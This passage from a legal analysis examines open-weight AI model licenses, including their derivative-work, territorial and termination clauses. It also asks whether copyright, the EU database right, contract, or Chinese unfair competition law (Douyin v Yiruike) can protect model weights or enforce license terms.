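K3's license applies to "derivative works" without defining them. The term seems to cover fine-tuned copies, because it comes just after a mention of fine-tuning and modifying the model. Nothing in the license suggests that it covers the small model in the example, and Moonshot could easily have included such models, as DeepSeek did. Still, a host planning to sell access to such a model would be relying on a phrase that lawyers developed for books and films.

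Nvidia's license for Prismer has a different problem. It allows Nvidia to use the model "and any derivative works" commercially. Nvidia may only have wanted to exempt itself from the ban on commercial use, but Mitchell points out that the wording could also cover other people's derivatives. Nvidia could then sell a university's improved version of the model, while the university could not.

### Territorial exclusions

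Tencent's license "does not apply in the European Union, United Kingdom and South Korea", so someone in Seoul has no permission from Tencent at all. MiniMax's H3 license excludes those places as well as the United States.

Meta's Llama 4 license withholds permission for the multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text) from people who live in the EU and companies with their main place of business there. The restriction applies to a French company even if it rents a server in Virginia, but not to an American company with an office in Paris. People in the EU may still use a finished product that contains Llama 4, so a German startup could subscribe to an American rival's app but not build the same app itself.

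### Termination

Prismer's license ends automatically as soon as the user breaks a rule, with no opportunity to fix the violation. CC BY-NC 4.0 also ends automatically, but it is reinstated if the user corrects the violation within 30 days of discovering it. Meta's license for Llama 4 lets Meta end the agreement after a breach, and the user must then delete the model.

The licenses for K3 and M2.7 grant permission "subject to the following conditions" but have no termination clause. If a company with a very popular app forgets to display "Kimi K3" for a month and then adds it, the K3 license does not settle whether the company lost its permission for that month, lost it permanently, or kept it and only breached a duty to Moonshot to display the name.

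## Does copyright protect model weights?

When someone breaks one of these licenses, the developer's legal position depends largely on whether copyright protects the weights. If it does, anyone who copies them without permission infringes, including people who never agreed to the license. If it doesn't, the developer has to rely on other law. The Leaflet's *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights* argues that this mostly means contracts, though a Beijing court protected a model under unfair competition law in Douyin v Yiruike.

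Suppose someone deletes the license from a copy of Kimi K3 and uploads the weights under another name. A large cloud company then downloads that copy and sells access to it. If copyright protects the weights, Moonshot could sue the company for copying them without permission from anyone entitled to give it. Otherwise, the company needed no permission, and it has no contract with Moonshot.

Territorial exclusions have the same weakness. Tencent's refusal to license Hunyuan in South Korea restricts people there only if the law requires them to have permission. Much less is at stake for permissive licenses, since they would lose only the requirement to keep a notice.

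In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), Princeton computer scientist Henderson and Stanford law professor Lemley argue that US copyright law probably does not protect weights in most cases. They point out that people who get something from its maker don't always have to accept the maker's conditions. They write that it would be bizarre for a dictionary's publisher to control how readers use the words they learned from it.

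Even if copyright covered weights, a licensor could not use it to enforce every term in a license. American courts distinguish conditions, which limit the copyright permission itself, from covenants, which are only promises. In Jacobsen v. Katzer (2008), a federal appeals court treated the terms of an open source license as conditions, so breaking them was infringement. In MDY v. Blizzard (2010), another appeals court held that breaking a term is infringement only if the term is connected to one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying. Blizzard's ban on bots in its game *World of Warcraft* had no such connection, so breaking it was not copyright infringement.

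K3's rule for hosts would probably have a better chance of being enforced through copyright than Blizzard's ban, because it limits who may copy and run the model commercially. DeepSeek's old ban on spreading falsehoods looks more like a covenant, because posting a false story written with V3 makes no extra copy of the weights.

### Authorship in the United States

No American court has decided whether copyright protects model weights. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also reports no settled precedent and describes protection as unlikely, but it relies on Henderson and Lemley for this. The case against protection therefore rests on analogies with works that courts and the Copyright Office have already considered.

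The main difficulty is finding an author. At the start of training, θ is usually a set of random numbers. A program runs the model on some of the data, measures its error L, and changes every number slightly in the direction that reduces the error. In its simplest form, each step is

θ_new = θ_old − η∇L(θ_old)

where ∇L, the gradient, gives the direction in which the error grows fastest and η is the size of the step. The program repeats this many thousands of times. People choose the data, the architecture, the way of measuring error and η. Nobody chooses the numbers in θ, and nobody could say in advance what they will be.

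Henderson and Lemley compare this to the way people use image and text generators. In 2023 the Copyright Office announced that it would not register what a machine produces without creative input from a human author. It compared a prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist. Someone who asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare can expect Shakespearean language, but the program determines the rhymes and the words in each line. The Office requires a human author to have had "creative control" and to have "actually formed" the expressive parts of the work.

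By this standard a developer has, if anything, a weaker claim than someone who writes a prompt. Henderson and Lemley give the example of researchers who want a model to express a particular political viewpoint, so they collect texts that express it and keep updating the weights until the model's answers match. The researchers choose the viewpoint, but the training program computes the weights that produce those answers.

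The courts have supported the Office's general rule. Stephen Thaler tried to register an image and named his AI system as its sole author. The Office refused, a federal court agreed, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026 (Mills, 2026, *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*). The case gives limited support to the argument against copyright in weights, because Thaler claimed that no human had contributed anything creative, which no AI developer would say about its own model. The Supreme Court also sets no precedent by declining a case.

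A developer's best reply is probably that photographers don't place each dot of a picture either. In Burrow-Giles v. Sarony (1884), the Supreme Court accepted a photographer as the author of a portrait of Oscar Wilde because he had arranged the pose, costume and light. A developer likewise makes many choices before a machine produces the result, and some take skill and taste. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) treats it as an open question whether choosing the data, algorithms and parameters is enough for authorship.

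The comparison with photography has a weakness, though. A portrait shows the pose and light that the photographer chose, but a developer who included more poetry in the training data could not point to the part of the weight file that reflects that choice. The choice may show in the model's outputs, but those are separate works with authorship problems of their own. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?*, a legal article first published in January 2024, accepts that control of the training process might count as authorship, but adds that the result is often both unpredictable and impossible to interpret.

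The developer's claim is stronger where people edit weights directly. Researchers have found ways to change a particular fact or behavior in a trained model without retraining all of it. Henderson and Lemley acknowledge these methods but note that they affect only a small share of what a model does. A person who edited a model this way might have some claim to the edits. That would be of little use to a company that wants to control a whole weight file, because automatic training produced nearly all of it.

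### Function and object code

Section 102(b) of the US Copyright Act excludes procedures, processes, systems and methods of operation from protection, whatever form they take. In Computer Associates v. Altai (1992), a federal appeals court applied the same idea to software and refused to protect elements that are "necessarily incidental" to a program's function. Weights determine how a computer turns an input into an output, and training selects them only for that purpose. Henderson and Lemley conclude that weights are probably functional and therefore unprotectable, even if a human author could be found.

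One objection is that people who download weights copy the entire file, whereas in most of the software cases the defendant copied a functional part of a program, such as its interface, and wrote the rest independently. In Apple v. Franklin (1983), a federal appeals court held that copying a whole program infringes even when the copy is in object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes. Like weights, object code is a long series of numbers that few people can read, is meant to make a machine do something, and is generated automatically by a program (the compiler).

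Henderson and Lemley distinguish model weights from object code mainly by where the numbers come from. A compiler translates source code that a programmer wrote, so the object code is the programmer's work in another form. Training doesn't translate anything the developer wrote into weights.

Treating the data and the training program as the source code, and training as the compiler, creates new problems for the analogy. Two training runs on the same data with different random starting points produce different weights, so much of the file's content comes from chance rather than the source. The developer also didn't write most of the data, so if the weights were a translation of it, their natural owners would be the novelists, journalists and forum posters who did. The developer might own the part that came from its training program, but that program is only a small part of the source. Henderson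 and Lemley doubt that even choosing the data makes a developer an author.

Proving that someone copied the whole weights file doesn't help the developer much either. In Feist v. Rural (1991), a publisher took listings from a small telephone company's directory, including four fake entries the company had planted to catch copyists. These were strong evidence of copying, but the publisher still won in the Supreme Court because an alphabetical list of names and numbers had no originality to protect, even against word-for-word copying.

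### Choosing the training data

In *Feist*, the Supreme Court also said that copyright can protect a collection of facts if someone selected or arranged them with at least minimal creativity. A developer might therefore claim copyright in its selection of training data, and then in the weights as a product of that selection.

Henderson and Lemley doubt that most datasets would qualify for copyright. Many developers start with Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, and use automatic filters to remove the bad ones. Taking everything available on the internet isn't a creative selection. Any copyright would cover only deliberate, individual decisions about what to keep, and the developer would still not own the pages. Henderson and Lemley may underestimate the work some developers put into their data, for example when they pay people to write and choose good answers. Such a collection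 might well have its own copyright.

Copying a model's weights, however, is not the same as copying the collection it was trained on. An editor who picks 10,000 poems by hand and trains a model on them has a reasonable claim to copyright in the anthology. But a person who copies the weights can't recover the table of contents, and may not be able to tell whether a given poem was in the collection. US law counts something as a derivative work only if it is substantially similar to the original, and a file of numbers hardly resembles an anthology. Henderson and Lemley add that some training examples change a model a great deal, while later training completely overwrites what the model learned from others.

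They also describe a way around this. A company could write some text itself, train the model until it has memorized it, and then argue that anyone who copies the weights also copies the text. This resembles planting invented entries in Rural's phone book, except that the text would be original. Henderson and Lemley think the approach is technically dubious and don't expect developers to try it, because people suing AI companies make much the same argument about their own books and articles. OpenAI told the court in the *New York Times* case that such reproduction was "highly anomalous", and a developer would struggle to defend itself that way while claiming in another case that its model stores text.

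The developer's strongest copyright claim is to the software that runs the model, because people wrote it. But others can run the same weights with different software, as users of DeepSeek-V3 have done. In Google v. Oracle (2021), the Supreme Court allowed Google to copy part of the Java programming interface so that programmers could use it in a new system. Henderson and Lemley expect similar reasoning to protect people who write compatible software for running weights. A split license therefore tends to leave the code open and restrict the weights, even though copyright in the weights is more doubtful.

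### Originality in the European Union

European copyright law leads to a similar result for slightly different reasons. A work must be its author's own intellectual creation. In the BSA case (C-393/09), which concerned the graphical interface of computer programs, the EU's Court of Justice held that components are not original where their technical function dictates their expression. Wolters Kluwer's article applies this to weights, on the grounds that each weight is a simple instruction that can only be expressed as a number. The article lists Hao-Yun Chen, Peter Slowinski and Begoña Gonzalez Otero as scholars who seem to reject copyright in models for such reasons.

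Originality should be judged across the whole file of weights, because a single number, like a single word in a novel, isn't original. A model's function leaves considerable freedom in what that file contains. In a typical network, swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their connections, produces a different file that gives exactly the same answers. Training again from another random start produces yet another file, perhaps with nearly the same abilities.

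An intellectual creation requires someone to make free and creative choices. Even where several sets of weights could perform the same function, the random starting point and the order of the training data determine which set ends up in the file, rather than a creative choice by the developer. To win, a developer would have to find choices in the file that were not determined by the task or by chance.

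### The EU database right

The EU also has a database right that the United States lacks. Directive 96/9 protects databases that took a substantial investment, even when nothing in them is original. For 15 years, the owner can stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of the contents. Wolters Kluwer's article argues for using this right to protect weights. If the right applied, a developer could act against a fine-tuned copy without relying on a contract, because such a copy usually keeps a substantial part of the original weights.

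Weights must first count as a database, which the Directive defines as a collection of independent materials, arranged methodically and individually accessible. A weight file is arranged methodically, and a program can look up any number in it by layer and position. Independence is harder to establish. In the OPAP case (C-444/02), about lists of football matches, the Court of Justice explained that materials are independent if people can separate them without affecting their value. For example, the date of one match is useful to a fan who knows nothing about the others.

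The Court later took a broader view in Verlag Esterbauer (C-490/14), where Bavaria objected to a publisher using the state's topographical maps to make maps for cyclists. The Court held that a topographical map can be a database, and that courts should assess the value of the extracted information to anyone interested in it, not just to a typical user. Wolters Kluwer's article infers that weights can qualify too, since some people value them.

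But people value the weights as a complete file. A cyclist can use the position of a single path from a Bavarian map, whereas a single weight of 0.0137 is useless without the billions of others. Some parts of a model are more independent. For example, programmers sometimes reuse a language model's table of tokens, which has a row of numbers for each token, in other models. Even there, a row means little without other rows to compare it with. One could argue that the weights are independent, but that stretches what the Court said about maps.

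Investment is a harder problem. In BHB v William Hill (C-203/02), the British Horseracing Board tried to stop a bookmaker from using the Board's lists of runners online. The Board had spent heavily on its database, but the Court of Justice counted only money spent on finding and collecting existing materials, not on creating them. The Board itself decided which horses would run in which race, so the money it spent drawing up the lists was spent on creating materials and didn't count.

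Training also looks a lot like creation. DeepSeek used its computing to produce new numbers rather than collect existing ones. Developers do spend money gathering existing text from the web, and that spending may give them a right in the training dataset, but not in the weights.

The article offers several ways around the *BHB* ruling, including that training organizes information that already existed in the training data instead of creating it, and that weights are only numbers, which exist already. The argument about numbers would also have applied to the Board, which lost even though the horses' names existed before it put them on its lists. The argument that training organizes information is better, and the article supports it with a suggestion by the legal scholar Matthias Leistner. He writes that expensive structuring of raw data might count as investment in presenting a database's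 contents, which the Directive also protects. But presentation normally helps people find what is in a database. A model can answer questions about its training data, but nobody can browse that data by reading the weights.

If a court accepted one of these arguments, the right could last a long time, because a substantial new investment starts another 15-year term. Retraining a model might therefore renew its protection, although the article notes that the result might count as a different database. But only people and companies based in the EU can hold the right. Of the developers whose licenses the previous section compared, Mistral would most clearly qualify. Moonshot, Alibaba, Meta and Amazon would have to show that an EU subsidiary had made the weights, which would be difficult if the training and the spending happened elsewhere.

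### Computer-generated works in the United Kingdom

British law is unusual in assigning an author to works that a computer generates without a human one. Section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats whoever made the arrangements necessary for creating such a literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work as its author. For a model, that would presumably be the developer, who prepared the data, wrote or chose the training program and paid for the computing. In Nova v Mazooma (2006), a dispute about pool video games, the High Court similarly credited the images on the screen to the game's programmer, not the player.

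A weight file might also count as a "literary work" under the Act, which includes tables and computer programs in that category and treats any notation or code as writing. On this point, a developer would have a better argument suing in London than in New York.

The obstacle to protecting weights under section 9(3) is the requirement of originality. In THJ v Sheridan (2023) the Court of Appeal confirmed that a work must be its author's own intellectual creation, the same test as in the EU. Something without a human author seems unlikely to pass. If courts insist on the test, section 9(3) would protect almost nothing, but if they relax it for computer-generated works, weights might plausibly qualify. The British government has consulted on abolishing this protection, so developers would be unwise to depend on it.

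Since leaving the EU, Britain has also had its own database right for makers based in the UK. It comes from the same Directive, so a developer would face the same questions about independence and investment. A company such as Stability AI, the London developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion, could try to use it.

### Other people's works inside the weights

Courts have said much more about whether weights contain copies of the songs, pictures or books in the training data than about whether copyright protects the weights themselves. The two questions are easy to confuse. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) traces some of the confusion to the US Copyright Act, which uses the word "copy" to define both what copyright protects and what infringes it. According to that paper, the Act does not settle whether weights are a copy. A work may count as fixed in the weights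 if people can reliably reproduce it from them.

The Munich Regional Court has twice decided that weights can contain copies. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists, won there against OpenAI in November 2025 and against Suno, an American music-generation company, on 31 July 2026. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) lists four infringements in the Suno case: copying during training in the United States, copying through memorization in the model in Germany, offering the model to the public, and producing the outputs. The Munich Eye's *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA* reports that the court's order covers six well-known German songs, and Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026) reports that Suno must pay damages.

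The judges concluded that the songs had to be in the model in some form, because simple prompts repeatedly produced lyrics and melodies that were identical or very similar to the originals. Suno argued that its system neither stored nor reproduced the songs. The court compared the model to a JPEG picture or an MP3 recording, which also loses some of the original but still counts as a copy.

Experts disagree about whether a model contains copies of its training texts, as Pinsent Masons' *Munich court rises to prominence in AI copyright litigation* explains. Critics say that a model stores only scattered information and assembles a text from probabilities when someone enters a prompt. This objection is persuasive for most training data, which a model can't repeat. It is less persuasive when a short prompt returns nearly all of a song's lyrics, since the user did not supply those words. Both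 rulings come from a court of first instance, and a higher German court could disagree.

In November 2025, the High Court in London ruled on a case that Getty Images, which licenses photographs, had brought against Stability AI over Stable Diffusion. Part of the case failed because the training had taken place outside the UK. Getty also argued that the model itself was an infringing copy, which would have made importing it into Britain unlawful. The court rejected this because the weights did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. The ruling may not stand, because Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

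The two courts had somewhat different evidence. GEMA could show that the model output particular songs, and the Munich judges inferred that the model contained them. A court could accept that a model contains a few famous songs and still find that it doesn't contain millions of ordinary photographs. The EU's Court of Justice may soon say more about outputs. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the Court thinks Google could be liable when its Gemini model's answers infringe copyright. The Court could decide that question without ruling on the weights.

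None of these rulings gives a developer copyright in its weights. If a model contains copies of songs as an MP3 does, the rights to those songs still belong to the people who wrote them. A finding that a model contains such copies could even damage the developer's own claim in the United States, because section 103 of the Copyright Act does not protect any part of a work that uses earlier material unlawfully.

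The Munich rulings make one of Henderson and Lemley's scenarios more realistic in Germany. If a developer wrote a song and its model reproduced the song on request, a host that copied the weights might infringe the developer's copyright in the song. But the developer would own nothing else in the file, so a rival could try to remove the song with further training and keep the rest of the model.

More likely, people who comply fully with a weight license will still face claims from third parties. Suppose a host in Munich offers an open-weight music model under the MIT License, and the model has memorized a song in GEMA's catalogue. The developer can't license the song because it doesn't own the rights. Under the Munich court's reasoning, the host could be infringing by keeping the weights on its server, even before a customer asks for the song. Under the High Court's ruling, a host in London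 with the same file would have to worry mainly about what the model produces.

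## Can contract or unfair competition law enforce the terms?

Without copyright, a developer can still argue that the user promised to follow the terms. A contract can restrict things that no intellectual property right covers, but it generally binds only the people who agreed to it. In the United States, it may not bind even them, because federal copyright law overrides some contracts. In China, a company has won damages for a copied AI model under unfair competition law, which requires neither copyright nor a contract.

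### Agreeing to a license

Whether a user has agreed depends mostly on how the developer presents the terms. American courts enforce "clickwrap" agreements, where the user clicks to accept, but usually not "browsewrap" terms, which are posted on a website for visitors to find. Henderson and Lemley report that in Chabolla v. ClassPass (2025) a federal appeals court placed a third kind, sign-in pages that mention the terms near the button, between the two.

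People who download Llama from Meta's official repository have to click to accept the license, so Meta could easily show that they agreed. DeepSeek's old license for V3 was a file in a public repository. That is closer to browsewrap, since people could download the weights without opening the file.

A company would find it harder than a hobbyist to deny agreeing to such a file. In Register.com v. Verio (2004), a federal appeals court held Verio to terms that appeared only after each database search, because Verio searched the database every day and knew the terms. In Artifex v. Hancom (2017), a California court allowed a contract claim over software licensed under the GPL, a widely used open source license, to proceed. Hancom had signed nothing, but it had publicly stated that it used the program under that license.

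The GPL states that nothing else permits users to modify or distribute the program, so anyone who does either appears to have accepted its terms. A weight license may lack this advantage. If copyright doesn't cover weights, a host could argue that it copied Kimi K3 because anyone is free to, not because it accepted Moonshot's offer.

### Copies from someone else

A contract binds only the parties to it, a rule known as privity. Henderson and Lemley point out that people regularly re-upload models with the license changed or missing. Someone who downloads such a copy has made no agreement with the original developer.

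A pass-through clause requires each user to impose the license terms on the next, but if a user fails to do so, the next one hasn't agreed to anything. Mistral's wording about third-party copies of Devstral 2 also can't bind a company that never accepted the license, unless Mistral has copyright or some other right in the weights.

When the first user does pass on the terms, the developer may be able to enforce them as a third party whom the agreement was meant to benefit. The Software Freedom Conservancy, an American non-profit, is making a similar argument in its lawsuit against the television maker Vizio. It didn't write the GPL software in Vizio's televisions, but it claims that the license entitles buyers like itself to the source code. The open source lawyer Meeker (2024) explains in *Data Scraping Opinion Implications for AI and Open Source Copyright Issues* that the Conservancy relies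 purely on contract and wants an order to release the code, not damages. Vizio tried and failed to move the case to federal court by arguing that copyright law overrode the claim.

A developer can also sue someone who persuades a user to break a contract. In MDY v. Blizzard, the court let Blizzard pursue a claim that a maker of game-playing bots had interfered with its contracts with players. A company that paid a researcher to strip the license from a model could face the same kind of claim, but a company that found the stripped copy a year later probably could not.

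Henderson and Lemley consider whether restrictions could bind each new holder of a model, as some restrictions on land bind each new owner. Courts have occasionally allowed this for software and physical goods, but they dislike it. The restriction must also attach to property, and a developer may have no property rights in the weights.

### Remedies

Copyright would give an American developer much stronger remedies than contract. A court can order an infringer to stop. If the developer registered its work in time, the court can also award up to $150,000 for willful infringement without proof of loss.

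This is why the difference between a license condition and a promise mattered in Jacobsen v. Katzer. Robert Jacobsen gave away software for controlling model trains, and a company used some of his files without the required credits. The trial court treated the credit requirement as a promise and refused an injunction. The appeals court treated it as a condition of the copyright license, relying partly on the words "provided that", and sent the case back for the judge to reconsider. K3's license also puts conditions on its permission. But such a condition only works against someone who needs permission, so if there is no copyright in K3, its conditions are promises at best.

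When someone breaks a contract, courts normally award the other side the money it lost. Moonshot could ask for the fee a host should have paid, and its agreements with other hosts would help it prove the amount. If an app fails to display "Kimi K3", the loss is hard to measure and might be close to nothing. Someone who used V3 to spread lies about a hospital would have broken DeepSeek's old terms, but the hospital would suffer most of the loss.

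American courts order a party to perform a contract only when damages would be inadequate. Chinese law offers this remedy more readily, since its Civil Code lists continued performance among the ordinary remedies for breach. DeepSeek chose Chinese law for its old agreement, but it would still need a foreign court's help to enforce the agreement against a company with no presence in China.

### When copyright law overrides a contract

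Section 301 of the US Copyright Act prevents states from creating rights equivalent to copyright. Contract law is state law, so a user who breaks a weight license can argue that the Act overrides, or preempts, the developer's claim. Most courts ask whether the claim involves an extra element that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim, but they disagree about whether a promise is enough.

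ProCD v. Zeidenberg (1996) is the leading case in favor of enforcing such contracts. ProCD sold CDs of listings from thousands of phone books, cheaply to people who agreed to non-commercial use and at a higher price to businesses. Matthew Zeidenberg bought the cheap version and sold access to the listings online. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, assumed that copyright didn't protect the listings but still enforced the license. It reasoned that copyright restricts everyone, while a contract restricts only its parties, and that someone who found the disc in the street could ignore the license. The same reasoning protects a weight license from preemption by copyright law, but it also means the license doesn't bind people who get the weights without agreeing to it.

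The Second Circuit, in New York, took the opposite view in ML Genius v. Google (2022). Genius runs a website where fans transcribe song lyrics. It accused Google of copying the transcriptions through an intermediary and displaying them in search results, contrary to Genius's terms. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and Google said it had paid the people who did. The court held that copyright law preempted the claim because Genius was trying to control the reproduction of copyrighted material, which copyright already governs.

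Henderson and Lemley write that many courts follow *ProCD*, while the Second, Sixth and perhaps Ninth Circuits do not. The Ninth Circuit covers California, where many AI companies are based.

Section 301 would usually apply to weights even if copyright doesn't protect them. Courts have held that the Act preempts claims over more material than it protects, since otherwise states could restore rights that Congress had refused to grant. The Eleventh Circuit disagreed in *Dunlap v. G&L Holding* (2004), a case about a business idea, reasoning that ideas fall outside copyright's subject matter altogether. Henderson and Lemley think *Dunlap* is plainly wrong. But if a court followed it and treated weights as a pure method of operation, the developer would lose its copyright claim but keep its contract claim.

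Even a court that follows *ProCD* could find that a contract conflicts with the purposes of copyright law. Judge William Alsup of the federal court in San Francisco found such a conflict in X v. Bright Data (2024). Bright Data had collected and sold public posts from the social network X. X didn't own the posts, and Alsup held that its terms would create a private copyright system, with no room for fair use, over material that Congress had left open to the public. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*, on Eric Goldman's blog, the law professor Guy Rub welcomes this approach and notes that it lets judges avoid the Ninth Circuit decisions that rejected preemption under section 301.

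Alsup distinguished the terms X imposed on hundreds of millions of users from a contract negotiated between two sophisticated companies. If other judges follow him, an agreement that Moonshot negotiates with a large cloud company would be safer than the public license that led the cloud company to negotiate.

### Bans on building competitors

Terms that stop people from building competing models, such as Tencent's rule on Hunyuan's outputs, are the most likely to fail. Henderson and Lemley compare this kind of ban to *Genius* because the developer, like Genius, wants to control what people do with material it doesn't own. They expect the Second Circuit to hold it preempted. A court that follows *ProCD* might enforce it, though they think such a case could persuade judges to reconsider that approach.

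Developers who enforce these bans also face competition law. Some American courts refuse to enforce a copyright that its owner has used to suppress competition, a defense called copyright misuse. A court did so in Lasercomb v. Reynolds (1990), where a software license barred the customer from developing rival software for 99 years. A developer could avoid that defense by relying on contract alone, but then it would face preemption. California also voids most agreements not to compete.

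Alibaba's terms for Qwen3.8-Max are less extreme because rival makers of AI work assistants can negotiate for permission. Those rivals could still argue that the clause is meant to restrict competition rather than to collect a fee.

### Non-commercial clauses

Courts are more likely to enforce non-commercial clauses, since the Seventh Circuit enforced one in *ProCD*. Like ProCD, MiniMax gave ordinary users generous terms in its M2.7 license and wanted businesses to negotiate or pay more. Even stricter courts often enforce a promise to pay, because copyright itself doesn't include a right to payment. Henderson and Lemley think courts might treat a non-commercial clause as a version of that promise.

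The comparison is imperfect because a person who agrees to non-commercial use hasn't promised to pay for anything. Henderson and Lemley argue that a developer who wants money could ask for it directly, while a ban on commercial use excludes competitors no matter what they offer. The Second Circuit would probably still preempt a clause that restricts copying. In *X v. Bright Data*, X's wish to be paid even counted against X.

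K3's rule for large hosts has the same problem, because the license requires an agreement but sets no price. A fixed royalty in the license would probably survive a preemption challenge more easily, and hosts would know what the model costs before they built a service on it.

### Use restrictions

Henderson and Lemley see more ways for use restrictions to survive. A rule against impersonating real people protects their privacy, and a rule against malicious code protects public safety. Neither has much to do with copying, so courts could find the extra element they look for. Judges may also want to enforce such rules. Vague rules, and rules that restrict copying under another name, would be less likely to survive. Judge Alsup's reasoning could threaten even rules like the first two, because they still give a developer private control over material it doesn't own.

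Developers also have the most difficulty proving damages when someone breaks these promises. The people most likely to break them may be hard to identify, or may have taken a copy without agreeing to any terms.

Developers have another reason not to test their terms in court. Many of them trained their models on data from websites whose terms forbid it, and a developer that persuaded a judge to enforce its own terms would help those websites sue it. Henderson and Lemley suggest that this may explain why Google hasn't taken action against the companies that reportedly collect YouTube videos for training.

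### Contracts in the European Union

European law is more favorable to these contracts. In Ryanair v PR Aviation (C-30/14), a price-comparison website had taken flight data from Ryanair's site after ticking a box to accept terms that prohibited this. The Dutch courts had found that neither copyright nor the database right protected the data. PR Aviation argued that it could rely on the Database Directive, which gives lawful users some freedoms that no contract can remove. The Court of Justice held in 2015 that the Directive doesn't apply to an unprotected database, so it doesn't stop the owner from restricting use by contract, subject to national law.

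Under *Ryanair*, a company can, oddly, restrict users of an unprotected database more than users of a protected one. If weights don't qualify for the database right, Mistral can apparently make its contracts as strict as French law allows. If they do qualify, lawful users could take insubstantial parts of the file whatever the license said, but Mistral could also sue people who never agreed to the license. Mistral would be better off with the right, since contract terms alone don't bind those people.

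### Hacking laws and trade secrets

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits people from bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. Published weights have no lock to bypass, and they may not be copyrighted works. Henderson and Lemley report that the US Copyright Office doesn't consider it circumvention when users fine-tune a model so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. The Act also forbids removing a work's license terms to conceal infringement, but that rule also depends on copyright.

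The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, is no more useful, because someone who runs downloaded weights on their own computer isn't using the developer's computers. Courts have also read the Act narrowly. In Van Buren v. United States (2021), the Supreme Court held that people don't break it merely by misusing information they were allowed to access. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled in a dispute over an AI agent that shops on Amazon for its users. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court attributed the access to the user and not to Perplexity, the agent's maker.

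Trade secret law protects valuable information only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A developer that publishes its weights has given up the secret, and a strict license can't restore it. In *论作为独立财产保护的人工智能模型参数* (2026), a Chinese law article on model weights, Liao Huijiao doubts that even weights released only to academics, as those of Meta's first Llama were, would be secret enough to qualify.

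Developers can still protect the code and data they don't publish. The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2026) describes a December 2025 ruling in which the Supreme People's Court found five defendants jointly liable for taking technical secrets from a visual recognition company. Han Kun concludes that training code and databases of labelled examples can qualify as technical secrets. A rival might therefore be free to use a published model but not to take the unpublished code behind it.

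### Douyin v Yiruike

On 15 June 2020 Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, introduced an effect that turned people into comic characters as they filmed themselves. Douyin had trained a model on photographs of real people paired with matching characters that artists had drawn by hand. Seven weeks later B612, a camera app run by Yiruike, introduced a very similar effect. Douyin's owner sued in Beijing for copyright infringement and unfair competition, and asked for more than 5 million yuan.

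Yiruike replied that another company had developed its model independently. Technical experts compared the two models for the trial court in Beijing's Chaoyang district. According to *科技法治典型案例集*, an official casebook from Beijing, the pictures matched in overall style, small details and even flaws. The models also had nearly the same structure, convolutional layer data, resolution and activation functions. (A convolutional layer scans an image for patterns, and an activation function determines how strongly each artificial neuron responds.) Yiruike could have obtained Douyin's model, and it produced no adequate records of its own data, training or adjustments. The court concluded that Yiruike had used the structure and parameters of Douyin's model.

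The Chaoyang court found unfair competition and awarded Douyin 1.5 million yuan, plus 100,000 yuan in costs. It dismissed Douyin's other claims, including copyright infringement. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld the judgment on 31 March 2025. National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) reports that the appeal court protected the model under unfair competition law but not copyright law. Liao criticizes the ruling for not properly examining whether a specific intellectual property law could protect parameters, so the ruling is weak evidence that copyright could never protect them.

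Both courts relied on Article 2 of China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law, a general clause that requires businesses to act honestly and follow business ethics. The appeal court found that Douyin had invested heavily in the model and gained users and income from it. Yiruike had avoided the cost of drawing and training, then used the result to compete for the same users. The court held that this violated the accepted ethics of the AI industry and harmed both Douyin and consumers.

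In September 2025 the Supreme People's Court included the case in its annual list of typical unfair competition cases. China IP Law Update's *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (2025) explains that the Court publishes such cases so that judges apply the law consistently. The cases aren't binding precedents, but a developer suing over copied weights in China would cite this one.

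The comparison of the models may be weaker evidence of copying than it seems. Liao notes that the "parameters" the court listed included the number of channels in each layer, the size of the grid that scans the image and how far it moves at each step. Engineers choose these settings before training, so they are part of the architecture f rather than the learned weights θ. Two teams could choose the same settings and train different weights. Yiruike's failure to produce records and the matching flaws in the pictures are better evidence. But the flaws might have another explanation, since some commentators suspect that Yiruike trained its own model on Douyin's outputs.

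### Published weights in China

Douyin shipped its model inside its app, and Yiruike may have extracted it from there. Douyin hadn't offered the weights to other developers. Moonshot, by contrast, invites people to download and modify K3, so copying alone can hardly be unfair. Moonshot would have to show that breaking the license made the copying unfair.

Another case in the Beijing casebook supports that argument. A company had recorded 1,505 hours of spoken Mandarin and published 200 hours of it under an open license. A Shanghai company offered those 200 hours on its website to attract registered members. It claimed to have followed the license's rules on attribution and non-commercial use.

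The Beijing Internet Court held that the recordings were not a copyrightable compilation, because their selection and arrangement weren't original. They weren't a trade secret either, because the company had published them. The court still found unfair competition under Article 2. It treated compliance with the open license as an important factor in deciding whether someone who uses published data has acted ethically. The Shanghai company had to pay 100,000 yuan in damages and 2,300 yuan in costs, and a higher court upheld the decision.

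This reasoning about a dataset extends fairly easily to a model. A large host in China that sold K3 without signing Moonshot's agreement would be using an expensive product to compete with its developer, contrary to terms it knew about. Moonshot would have a good case even if the host had never formally accepted the license.

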